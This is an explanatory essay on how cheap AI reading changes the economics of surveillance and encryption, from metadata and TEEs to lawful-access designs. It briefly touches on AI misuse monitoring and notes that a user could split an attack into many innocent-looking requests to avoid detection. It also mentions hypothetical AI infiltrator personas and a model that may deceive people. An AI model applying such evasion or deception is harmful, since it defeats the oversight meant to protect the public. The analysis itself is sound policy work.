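| Unencrypted cloud backups | Everyone whose keys the storage company holds | The law, and users who turn on encryption |
| Conversations with chatbots | All of a provider's users | The law, and how long the provider keeps them |
| Seized phones | One person at a time | Police need the phone in their hands |
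| Spyware | Usually one person at a time | The price of hacking tools and the risk of discovery |
| Infiltrators | One group at a time | Somebody has to let them in |

### Metadata and purchased data

Encrypted apps leave behind very different amounts of metadata. A January 2021 FBI guide, obtained by the transparency group Property of the People, lists what investigators could get from each app. Signal could give them little more than the dates when a user registered and last connected. WhatsApp could report the sender and recipient of each of a target's messages every 15 minutes. Both apps use an encryption protocol designed by Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal. According to the November 2026 Conversations with Tyler interview *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, he has also worked on whether the company can see users' contacts or the names of their groups.

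American investigators need a court order for each WhatsApp account they monitor this way, but only the law imposes that limit. WhatsApp's servers need a destination for every message, so a government that could make the company log every delivery would get a map of who talks to whom across the country.

Data brokers buy location histories and other records from apps and advertising companies and resell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have taken the view that they may still buy similar data without one. In correspondence that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections. These records show which computers exchanged data and when, even when the traffic is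 encrypted.

One purchase of location data can cover millions of people. Suppose the data show that a phone spends its nights at one address, visits a cancer clinic every Tuesday and was at a union meeting last week. An analyst might need an hour to turn that trail into a short biography, but a language model could write one for every phone in the file, the use that worried Amodei. The files cover only people whose apps sell their data, though, and they don't reveal what anyone said at the places they visited.

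### Cloud backups

Backups can expose messages that were encrypted when sent. Apple's iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, but Knodel and colleagues explain that storage on iCloud, Apple's backup service, is not by default. Users can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which end-to-end encrypts most of what they store there, but not their mail, contacts or calendars. In its guide, the FBI told investigators that Apple could supply the keys to a suspect's iCloud backup, and that the backup might also contain WhatsApp messages.

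Turning on the setting protects only one person's copy. If Ana encrypts her backups and Ben doesn't, their conversation is still readable in Ben's. Suppose each member of a group has a chance q of keeping an unencrypted backup, independently of the others. In a group of n people:

**chance that a readable copy exists = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If q is 30%, the chance is 51% for two people and 97% for ten.

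Wherever the storage company holds the keys, backups can be used to reach the whole population's messages. Since 2018 a state-owned company has run iCloud for customers in mainland China, and Apple keeps the keys to their data in the country. Apple says it controls those keys. That may stop Chinese officials from taking data without going through Apple, but Apple must still obey Chinese law.

This route has narrowed elsewhere. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) notes that Google now encrypts phone backups end to end by default and that Apple has begun to follow. He adds that this was relatively easy because a server only has to store a backup, whereas an AI assistant has to process the contents of what it receives.

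### AI assistants inside encrypted chats

Suppose Ben comes back to a group chat with 200 unread messages and asks an assistant to summarize them. If a small model on his phone writes the summary, no message leaves the phone, and Knodel and colleagues consider this fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. But phones have limited memory and battery power, and cheap phones have much less than expensive ones. For harder requests, Ben's phone sends the messages to a more powerful model on a company's server.

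The server can't summarise encrypted messages, so in the simplest design Ben's phone sends it readable copies. The company can then read the messages that encryption was supposed to hide from it, and so can anyone who hacks the server or obtains a court order. The summary also exposes protected information, because the technical guarantee covers anything derived from the messages. Ana wrote some of those messages, but she didn't ask for a summary and may never learn that Ben did.

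Green distinguishes what end-to-end encryption guarantees from what companies promise users. The encryption guarantees only that messages travel securely between devices. If a phone then uploads them to a server that the company can read, the service is still end-to-end encrypted in the narrowest sense, but customers who were told that the company can't read their messages have good reason to feel misled.

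Knodel and colleagues would allow a server to process content only if no third party can see or use it and the server uses it solely to answer the user's request. They also want assistants to be off by default. They rule out training a shared model on private messages because models sometimes repeat parts of their training text, so one user's messages could appear in an answer to another user.

Some assistants are built into the phone's operating system, as Apple's already was in late 2024. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that over the past year both Google and Apple released AI features that can read the contents of apps, partly by analysing what is on the screen. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in that lets people connect ChatGPT's Mac app to their Apple Messages.

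Defaults determine how many people such a feature affects. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* reports that in July 2025 Google began letting its Gemini assistant use WhatsApp on Android phones unless the owner turned this off, and that many people were told only by email. If a default setting sends readable messages from hundreds of millions of phones to a company's server, a government can again get them from that one company. Far fewer conversations are exposed if each user has to turn the feature on. EFF therefore wants operating systems to read encrypted conversations only if the user opts in.

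Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). In October 2026 she warned of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer". Less than a month later, Signal released an update, on by default, that tries to keep AI agents out of its chats. App developers can therefore still do something, but the operating system draws the screen and controls what each app may do, so Signal's barrier depends on Google and Apple respecting it.

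### Trusted execution environments

In theory, a server could summarize Ben's messages without decrypting them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with scrambled data and return a scrambled answer that only the user can unscramble. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word in 2024. At that price, a 50-word summary would cost $250,000.

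Companies have turned instead to trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed areas of a processor that are meant to keep data hidden even from whoever operates the server. Messages arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them inside the TEE. The model then processes them as ordinary text, while the hardware blocks other software on the machine from reading them. The TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so that a phone can check the program before sending anything.

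End-to-end encryption depends on correct software and on a mathematical problem that experts have tried to solve for decades, while a TEE depends on a chip's design, everyone who made and installed the chip, and the people with access to the building. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. The user no longer has to trust the cloud company entirely, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

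WhatsApp's system, Private Processing, shows how much engineering this takes. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes what happens when someone asks for a summary:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. The phone connects to Meta through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
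3. The TEE sends its attestation. The phone compares it with a log of approved software that a third party keeps, and connects only if they match.
4. The phone encrypts the selected messages with a temporary key that only it and the TEE hold.
5. The model writes the summary inside the TEE and sends it back encrypted. The TEE keeps no copy of the messages.

Meta argues that people want AI help with their chats and that this design provides it without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. The feature is optional, and users can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy to keep a sensitive chat out of AI features. Meta promised to publish the software inside the TEEs so that outside researchers could inspect it. Any attempt to weaken the protection should either shut the system down or become publicly discoverable.

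Meta also concedes that researchers have repeatedly bypassed TEEs. It responds with layers of protection, including the relay, which prevents Meta from knowing who sent each request. An attacker who controls one server therefore can't steer a chosen person's messages to it.

The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several:

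- The attestation covered the main program but not some settings that the server loaded afterwards. A dishonest Meta employee could have used a setting to load code that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed.
- The software managing the server could have described a fake hardware device to the TEE, which would then have given that device access to protected memory.
- The system accepted the chip software's own claim about which security updates it had. Old, vulnerable software could simply have lied.
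- Nothing in the attestation showed when the TEE had produced it. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its attestation on a fake server indefinitely, and phones would have sent their messages there.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, including these, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features, but only if developers get hundreds of details right. Meta deserves credit for letting outsiders audit its system and for publishing what they found. But if a company with Meta's resources made these mistakes, smaller companies probably will too.

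Software fixes don't remove the physical risk. In October 2025 researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from TEEs on current Intel and AMD server chips. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not Meta, which controls the data centres. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes this point and argues that cloud privacy of this kind has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. It says anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it on their own device. Portnoy and Klosowski also find AI less concerning when it runs on the device, and conclude that secure messaging and server-side AI remain in conflict.

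Ordinary end-to-end encryption makes mass surveillance difficult but leaves a single suspect's phone open to attack. Private Processing makes it hard to single out a suspect, but an attacker who broke the whole system would get every message that users sent for processing during the attack. Earlier messages should not be exposed, because the TEEs are supposed to store nothing.

A government could also order Meta to install software that copies messages. If the system works as Meta intends, phones would refuse to connect to it, or it would appear in the log, where researchers could find it. But researchers can only recognise such software if they can rebuild the approved version and compare the two, and Trail of Bits found that this was still difficult.

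Green calls Apple's similar system, Private Cloud Compute, a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" but much better than sending messages to servers that employees can log into. The same seems true of WhatsApp's Private Processing. It is safer than pasting a private chat into an ordinary chatbot, but it adds a new risk for someone who would otherwise have read the 200 messages themselves.

He is more worried that an assistant with access to everything on a phone could answer questions from the police as easily as questions from its owner. Officials could ask it whether the user seems to be cheating on their taxes without looking at a single document. Better hardware can't fix this, because the risk would remain whether the model ran on the phone or in a perfect TEE. The owner's protection would depend on who is allowed to question the assistant. This also connects the problem to client-side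 scanning, in which software checks messages before the phone encrypts them.

### Chatbot conversations

People also tell chatbots things they might never send to a friend, and the company that runs the chatbot can usually read them. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against it. The order covered the private conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case. Removing names offers limited protection, because models were good at identifying people from masked interviews in the *AgentDoxx* experiment.

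Marlinspike compares talking to a chatbot to joining "a huge group chat with many, many more people". His main complaint is about how AI companies look for misuse. He says they score everything their users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He thinks the result is larger and more efficient than any earlier system of mass surveillance.

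The companies have serious reasons to monitor. A model can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, and training it to refuse doesn't always work, as Hussain's tests of ChatGPT showed. OpenAI found the Chinese protest-monitoring tool because it could see what the tool's developers typed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. OpenAI has also said that its reviewers may contact the police if a user seems about to seriously hurt someone.

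Marlinspike would have AI companies monitor their models instead of their users. The companies would train narrow models, each to detect one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general ones. This could reveal that a model deceives people or gives out dangerous instructions. It would do less about a person who splits an attack into 50 innocent-looking requests, because the company wouldn't see the pattern across those requests and so couldn't suspend the account for it.

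Even so, his comparison with mass surveillance is better than it may first sound. A government that wanted to search everyone's chatbot conversations would have to collect them, read them and rank the users by how suspicious they seem. A company that monitors for misuse has already done all three. The company looks for different things and may keep the results only briefly, but a government with a legal order could ask for the ranking as well as the conversations. It would then take the government almost no effort to get the conversations or to read them.

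Marlinspike also runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations he says only the user can read. Confer uses TEEs too, so this promise depends on hardware in a way that Signal's message encryption does not. He thinks the large AI companies could offer something similar, and Meta now does. Its private AI chat on WhatsApp, which runs on Private Processing, accepts only text, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Meta has also announced Side Chat, which would let people ask Meta AI for private help with a conversation they are having. AInauten's *Signal’s Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI* reports a plan to build Confer's technology into Meta AI.

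*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* points out that without a private chatbot, somebody who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. But that privacy also prevents the company's staff from reviewing conversations. Software inside the TEE could still refuse dangerous requests without creating a record, which would keep some of the safety benefit of review. Investigating a network of accounts, as OpenAI did with the Chinese tool, would be much harder.

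### Seized phones and infiltrators

Police can read the messages on an unlocked phone even if they were encrypted in transit. Commercial tools can also unlock many phones without the owner's help. By 2020, more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought phone-extraction tools, according to the research group Upturn. Using these tools costs far less than the $900,000 the FBI spent on the San Bernardino phone, but police still have to obtain each phone.

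Language models make each seized phone more useful to police. Detectives used to search ten years of messages for a few words, but now they can ask a model to read all of them. A phone also holds messages that other people wrote, so if police seize the phones of 20 organisers who each belong to several large groups, they may get the messages of thousands of people.

An infiltrator can read an encrypted group chat without hacking, because encryption protects the chat only from people outside the group. In March 2025 the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Signal's encryption worked as designed, and the journalist received the plans because he was a member of the group.

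Human infiltrators are expensive because they have to spend time in a group, remember their cover story and read everything. The AI-run accounts that Ball imagines would remove most of that labour. Suppose a group of 200 people produces 2,000 messages a day at 20 tokens each. Reading those 40,000 tokens once would cost four cents at $1 per million. Even if the account rereads a lot of context and writes a few replies, it might cost less than a dollar a day. Ten thousand such accounts could watch up to two million people, though the number would be lower because many people would belong to more than one group.

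Getting an AI persona into a group would be harder than reading the group's messages. A protest group that shares its invitation link publicly might not notice another stranger, but a family or a group of close friends would. Organisers can also insist on meeting new members in person, which an AI persona can't do, though this makes it harder for a movement to grow. Ball's scenario is still hypothetical, but if it came true, it would threaten large, open groups much more than private conversations between people who know each other.

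### Whether AI makes phone hacking cheap

Spyware gives an attacker everything the phone's owner can see. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect some phones without the owner tapping on anything. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users, and it fixed the flaw that let them in.

Spyware was not getting cheaper before AI could do much of this work. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten phones, plus a $500,000 setup fee. NSO's standard European price from 2018 to 2020 was $7 million for up to 15 phones at a time, according to testimony in WhatsApp's lawsuit against it. These are not prices per victim, because a customer could switch to new targets, and the contracts may have differed in other ways. The price of exploits, which use a flaw to break into a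 device, also rose as phone makers made their products harder to attack. A broker offered $1 million for a way into iPhones in 2015, and another offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024.

AI may reverse that trend. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke through a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The institute had secured the network without deliberately leaving a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

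Using that number in the formula from the first section may not be valid. If it were, hacking ten million phones at $168 each would cost about $1.7 billion, instead of $100 billion at the $10,000 assumed there. That would be close to the $1.12 billion total in the example with exceptional access, and encryption would lose most of its value as an obstacle to watching everyone.

However, the $168 figure comes from a test on a network, so it is not the price of hacking a phone. An intruder on a network can often move from one machine to the next. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a modern phone remotely, because the phone isolates each app from the others. The test had no active defenders, while Apple, Google and WhatsApp look for attacks on their users. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The test did not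 measure whether the models could stay hidden on a real person's phone for months.

The cost of spyware also behaves differently from the cost of a test run. Finding an exploit may cost millions of dollars, but using it on another phone costs very little. The danger for the attacker is that each use might expose it. Suppose developing an exploit costs F, and each phone attacked carries a chance d that somebody discovers the flaw and fixes it everywhere. The exploit then lasts for 1/d phones on average, so:

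**average development cost per phone = F × d**

If F is $5 million and d is one in 1,000, the cost is $5,000 per phone. If AI cut F to $50,000, the cost would fall to $50 per phone. Attacking ten million phones would then cost $500 million, but the attacker would need about 10,000 exploits, each using a different flaw that nobody had fixed. Phones may not contain that many usable flaws, so the supply of flaws could become a bigger obstacle than money.

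An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could use one exploit on everybody at once. It would probably work only until the next security update, but a government could copy years of stored messages in that time. Some attackers have already targeted far more people than individual suspects. In 2019 Google's security researchers revealed that a few hacked websites had been infecting visitors' iPhones for at least two years. The sites had thousands of visitors a week, and the spyware could copy messages from WhatsApp and iMessage. TechCrunch reported that the attack was aimed at Uyghurs, so the attackers had apparently accepted the risk of losing their exploits in order to reach a whole community.

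Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and they have an advantage because one update can protect a billion phones. People with old or cheap phones that no longer receive updates benefit least. An exploit for those phones never stops working, so d is effectively zero and a government could spread the exploit's cost over everyone who still carries such a phone. In a poor country, that could be a large share of the population.

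## 2025 and 2026: lawful access demands when reading is cheap

In 2025 encryption stopped American officials from reading messages in 486 wiretaps that judges had approved. Police can sometimes hack the suspect's phone instead, but few local forces can afford to. An agency that hacks phones also has a reason to keep the security flaws it uses secret, and doing so leaves everyone else exposed to them.

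Encryption can deprive child abuse investigators of the tip that starts a case as well as the evidence. Companies that can read their users' messages often check them for known abuse images, and American law requires them to report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In 2024 the centre received 20.5 million reports covering about 29.2 million incidents, down from 36.2 million reports in 2023. Part of the fall came from companies bundling related reports, but Meta had also begun to encrypt Facebook Messenger chats by default in December 2023. In 2023 the British government said that companies' reports led to about 800 arrests a month. Britain's National Crime Agency expected to lose 92% of the reports that came from Messenger because of encryption.

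These figures count reports, and many reports concern copies of the same pictures. Nobody seems to publish a count of child abuse investigations that encryption has stopped. In *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, the cryptographer Mayank Varia (2018) complained that American governments had never sorted their blocked cases by type, so researchers couldn't tell what kind of access would help. The type matters because a power to decrypt messages under a warrant helps once police have a suspect, but it doesn't restore the lost tips.

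The argument from principle, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that elected governments and judges should decide what police can read, not technology companies. A judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and a British government spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that "The online world is no different." Varia argues more carefully that end-to-end encryption upsets rules for investigations that societies worked out over centuries, so a democracy should choose it deliberately. Instead, Varia argues, a few companies turned it on for billions of people with a software update, and crime victims had no say.

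### The evidence police can already read

Critics of exceptional access reply that AI makes the remaining unencrypted evidence far more useful. A good example from before language models is the FBI's 2010 search for a group that had robbed banks in three cities in Arizona and Colorado. A witness had seen members of the group talking on a mobile phone, so agents obtained lists of phones that had connected to towers near each robbery. They looked for numbers on all three lists, which led them to a suspect without anyone reading a message.

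A language model can extend that kind of work to unstructured evidence. It can go through a suspect's bank records, emails, location history and seized phone, and put together a timeline in minutes. *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content".

This reply works well for robbery and less well for crimes that people commit by sending messages. Metadata might show that a man's account contacts dozens of teenagers who don't know each other, but it won't show what he sent them, which a prosecutor may need. The reply is also awkward for the defenders of encryption who make it, because if AI can learn so much from metadata, encryption protects the public less than they would like. The FBI's search exposed the records of 149,999 people, according to Monteiro.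 Researchers later designed a way for phone companies to keep the lists encrypted and give police only the numbers that appear on all of them.

Cheap reading also makes any new access more valuable, both to detectives and to governments with less interest in robbers.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to build or keep the ability to help with investigations. Officials need separate authority to obtain a particular person's data. But the notice can force a company to redesign its product, for example so that it keeps a copy of each user's key (Green, 2025, *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.*).

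In January 2025 the British government reportedly used this power to demand access to iCloud backups. Apple can already give police readable copies of these backups unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection. The *Washington Post* reported in February that the demand also covered data protected by that feature, for Apple users worldwide.

Green thought that Apple could not safely discuss such a demand, because China, the European Union and the United States might then ask for the same thing. Limiting compliance to British users would not have kept the demand secret, because Apple would have had to give Britain a different version of its software, and outside engineers would have noticed and asked why. Apple could therefore only contest the demand through lawyers, withdraw the feature from Britain, or leave the British market.

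Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain and also went to court. New users there have not been able to turn the feature on since 21 February 2025. Apple can't switch it off remotely for people who already use it. Its support page, quoted in Tsai's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026), says these users will get a period of time to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their accounts. Tsai wonders whether Apple will ever lock anyone out. Apple still had not set a deadline as of 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

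American politicians objected. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second one aimed at British users. According to the timeline in Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, this change ended Apple's original case. In July 2026 Apple filed a new complaint with the same court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, to challenge the narrower demand (Constantin 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

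The government had fought to keep all of this secret, including the fact that Apple was suing it. It told the tribunal that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard the arguments in September in three sessions: one in public, one without the campaign groups that had brought a parallel case, and one without the groups or Apple. On 19 November they rejected the government's claim and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They inferred that officials had authorised some of the press briefings about it, so Britain's enemies would learn very little from confirmation. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, say that no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

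The notice's wording is still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act gives ministers any power to regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with people's rights more than its purpose requires.

The government says that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep giving the help it has given police for years. This is a fair description for the many people who never turned on the stronger encryption, but Apple could never give this help for those who did, so it would be a new ability. In practice, the government has already got much of what it wanted without Apple building a backdoor, because a British user who buys a new iPhone and turns on iCloud backup now gives Apple a copy that it can decrypt.

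Outsiders learned about the order only because someone told a newspaper and Apple visibly withdrew a feature. A company that quietly changed its software might have left no such clues.

Apple's human rights argument has some support from *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 case about Telegram. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not make companies keep the ability to decrypt everyone's messages, largely because this would weaken security for all users. Monteiro cites a commentator who thinks the judgment leaves room for a method that would not weaken everyone's security, which researchers have been trying to design for years.

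### Spare keys and silent participants

The designs differ in what one more use costs, who has to cooperate, and whether anyone outside can see that it has happened.

In key escrow, the method behind Clipper, a government agency or a company holds a second key to people's messages. The keyholder can open all of the messages with hardly more effort than opening one, and no one else needs to know. Dividing the second key between a court and a company requires both to agree, but if both approve requests routinely, the millionth request takes no more effort than the first.

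The keys also attract thieves. Green points to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that got deep into American phone networks by compromising the systems built for wiretaps.

ARLEAS, a design by Green and two colleagues, adds public notice to a form of escrow. Police can open a message only after a judge authorises it and a notice appears in a public ledger. If the number of notices rose from 500 a year to five million, the public should be able to tell. That would be a valuable warning, although each interception would still take little effort. The ledger also can't stop a judge and a police force from abusing the system together.

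In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested leaving the encryption alone and changing who receives the message. When Ana writes to a group, her phone gets the members' keys from the company's server. The company would add an investigator's key to the list and stop the phones from notifying users of the new member. Critics called this the "ghost" proposal.

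Levy and Robinson proposed secretly adding an investigator to the chats of individual suspects. Varia notes that the investigator could read only messages sent after joining. The company has to help each time, but it only has to change the list of participants. Martin reports that the two officials expected the details of any such scheme to become public and doubted that criminals would switch apps in response. Each use, however, has to stay hidden from the people in the chat. Some apps let users compare security codes or check keys against a public log, so the company would have to weaken those checks or deceive the people using them.

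In 2018, agency staff still had to read the chats. At the rate used earlier, 40 short messages a day per person, reading the chats of a million people through a ghost would have required about 7,000 full-time readers. At ten cents per million tokens, a language model could read the same messages for $80 a day.

### Scanning on the phone

In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use client-side scanning to check photos being uploaded to iCloud. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple could look at the matching pictures and report the user. Experts quickly found flaws, including ways to create harmless pictures with matching fingerprints. Apple paused the plan and abandoned it in 2022.

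Scanning is the only one of these designs that could restore many of the lost tips, because it doesn't require a suspect. It also keeps pictures that don't match private from everyone, including Apple. These serious advantages explain why the European Union considered making such scanning compulsory in a law that opponents call "Chat Control". By early 2026 negotiators had removed the requirement, though some critics feared that other clauses could bring it back.

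Each additional scan costs the government nothing because the user's phone does the work. The software company has to cooperate once, to install the scanner. After that, changing what the scanner looks for only requires changing its list of fingerprints. Researchers could discover the scanner, but they can't tell from a fingerprint whether it belongs to an abuse image or a protest poster.

Fingerprint matching can find only copies of known pictures. To find new ones, or an adult grooming a child, software has to interpret the content. Green warned of laws that would have machine learning systems scan virtually every private message in this way. A language model used to detect grooming could be used to detect strike plans if someone changed its instructions. It would also make mistakes. In a country that sends two billion messages a day, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would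 produce 20,000 false reports daily, each accusing someone of a terrible crime.

The formula in the first section lists access and reading as separate costs. Client-side scanning with a language model nearly eliminates both, and it also makes the first selection of suspects.

### Designs that require a seized phone

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a design that works only on phones in police hands. Each phone would store a protected copy of its own passcode:

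1. Police seize the phone and start the unlocking process. The phone stays locked for a fixed waiting period.
2. The manufacturer checks the legal authority and supplies a code that works on that phone alone.
3. The phone unlocks, and from then on it displays a notice when it starts, so the owner can find out.

The waiting period prevents an officer from opening a phone while its owner is briefly away. Each use requires seizing another phone, and better language models don't make that easier. A government could collect phones in bulk at checkpoints, but it would have to keep each one for the whole waiting period, and thousands of people would notice that their phones were gone. The design doesn't give access to messages in transit, so it would not have helped with the 486 failed wiretaps.

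Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, had proposed a system similar to Savage's but without the waiting period or the notice. The cryptographer Eran Tromer described an attack on it that is also a problem for Savage's system. A criminal steals a victim's phone, then lets the police seize a fake one that displays the stolen phone's identifying code. When the police enter the unlock code, the fake phone sends it to the criminal. Savage outlined some defences but did not build them into a complete design.

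Manufacturers would also have to protect the keys that produce the unlock codes. Savage compares them to the keys companies already use to approve software updates. Green replies that a company might use an update key once a month, while police requests would arrive all day and many employees would have to handle them. Varia suggests processing requests in batches, as often as ordinary updates. This would reduce the risk, though a kidnapping investigation might not be able to wait.

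*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, or JJE, takes the manufacturer out of the decision. A group of custodians, such as courts, charities and universities, must first approve a request. The system then randomly picks other people as "delegates", and police must find them and get physical access to their devices before unlocking the suspect's phone. If each phone required ten delegates, unlocking a million phones would take ten million visits to strangers, some of whom would surely talk about it. The designers call this a social cost. They concede that this protection fails if police can secretly coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the delegates. A government willing to do either has few other limits left, but its police would still have to visit the delegates.

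### Crumple zones

In *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), Varia and Charles Wright, a computer scientist at Portland State University, proposed encryption that anyone can break by spending enough money. They named it after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

An ordinary message key is one of at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. In this design, the app uses that key to choose another from a much smaller set. An agency that wants the message has to try every key in the smaller set, using machines like the ones that mine Bitcoin. In a 2018 CyberWire interview, *Crypto crumple zones*, Wright estimated that the electricity would cost about $1,000 for 2⁶⁰ keys and about $1 million for 2⁷⁰.

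Those key sizes look too small. A common mining machine of the time used about 0.1 joules per billion guesses, so 2⁶⁰ guesses would have taken about 32 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars of electricity. The designers could fix this by making the keys nine or ten bits longer, but an error that small in key length could make everybody's messages hundreds of times cheaper to open than the public had been told.

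Before the agency can open any messages, it has to solve a much larger "abrasion" puzzle, which Wright priced at $150 million to $2 billion. A criminal might spend $1,000 to read a message worth $10,000, but would not spend $2 billion first. In Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018), Varia says he would replace the large puzzle every year or two, so governments would have to keep paying. The original puzzle had problems, and *Crumpled and Abraded Encryption* (Griffy, 2019) replaced it with a different construction.

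Once the app is installed, the agency doesn't need help from a company, a judge or anyone else, and nobody finds out. Any government with enough money can use it, including a hostile one. Varia suggests combining the puzzles with other designs, so that police would need a key as well as the money.

### What a budget buys

The cost of opening messages is a fixed entry cost plus a price for each message, so with budget B, entry cost I and price M:

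**messages opened = (B − I) ÷ M**

| Budget | Entry cost | Opened at $1,000 each | Opened at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $150 million | 850,000 | 850 |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $3 billion | $150 million | 2.85 million | 2,850 |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

Even at the lowest prices, $1 billion would pay to open only about 0.04% of the messages that a country of 50 million people sends in one day. Opening all of them would cost $2 trillion, and having a cheap language model read them would cost about $4,000.

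The same prices would also make ordinary police work difficult. An average American wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025. For that money, an agency that had already paid the entry cost could open 92 messages, little more than two days of one suspect's chats, and might miss the evidence it needed. Varia's answer is to charge mainly per person. At $100,000 per person, regardless of the number of messages, the agency in the first row could read everything that 8,500 people wrote.

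The agency can also get more for its money by choosing better. If a share p of the messages it opens turn out to be useful, then:

**cost per useful message = M ÷ p**

Suppose one message in 100,000 is evidence of a serious crime. An agency that opened 850,000 messages at random would find eight or nine pieces of evidence and pay about $100 million for each. Now suppose a model first uses metadata about who wrote to whom, when, and how much to pick messages of which one in 100 is useful. With the same budget, the agency would find 8,500 pieces of evidence at $100,000 each. The cost of each piece of evidence would fall by a factor of 1,000, even though the puzzles would be no easier to solve.

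The one-in-100 share is invented, and no agency would choose at random. A detective who starts with a known suspect might do as well without AI, but a model can study everyone. If each person's metadata for a month comes to 1,200 records of 20 tokens each, a model can process the records of all 50 million people in the country for about $120,000, at ten cents per million tokens. An analyst spending an hour on each person would need about 25,000 years of full-time work.

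This matters most when the agency's targets are easier to find than terrorists. A contact map could identify the 1,000 people at the centre of a protest movement. The agency could then open 850 messages from each of them, about three weeks of their conversations. The movement would lose its privacy even though the crumple zones protected almost everyone in the country. Wright accepts that the design would do little good in a country like North Korea, where the ruler could spend whatever he liked on finding critics.

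Wright and Varia tried to close this gap by applying the same idea to metadata. In their "airbag" design, the phone company encrypts each call record with a separate breakable key and keeps an encrypted index, so police can look up one number without decrypting every record. At $8 a record and 100 calls a month, watching one suspect costs about $10,000 a year, and watching 300 million Americans costs $2.88 trillion. The month of message records in the example above, which a model could study for $120,000, would first cost $480 billion to decrypt.

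The company would need only about twice the storage and little extra computing. But it has to see the records before it encrypts them, because it uses them to connect calls and send bills, so a government could order it to hand over a copy at that point. The airbag mostly protects records that the company has already stored.

### Limits without human readers

| Design | Cost of one more use | Who must cooperate | Who can tell |
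|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | Almost nothing | Keyholders | Keyholders, or everyone if there is a public ledger |
| Silent participant | Almost nothing | The messaging company | The company, and users if their checks still work |
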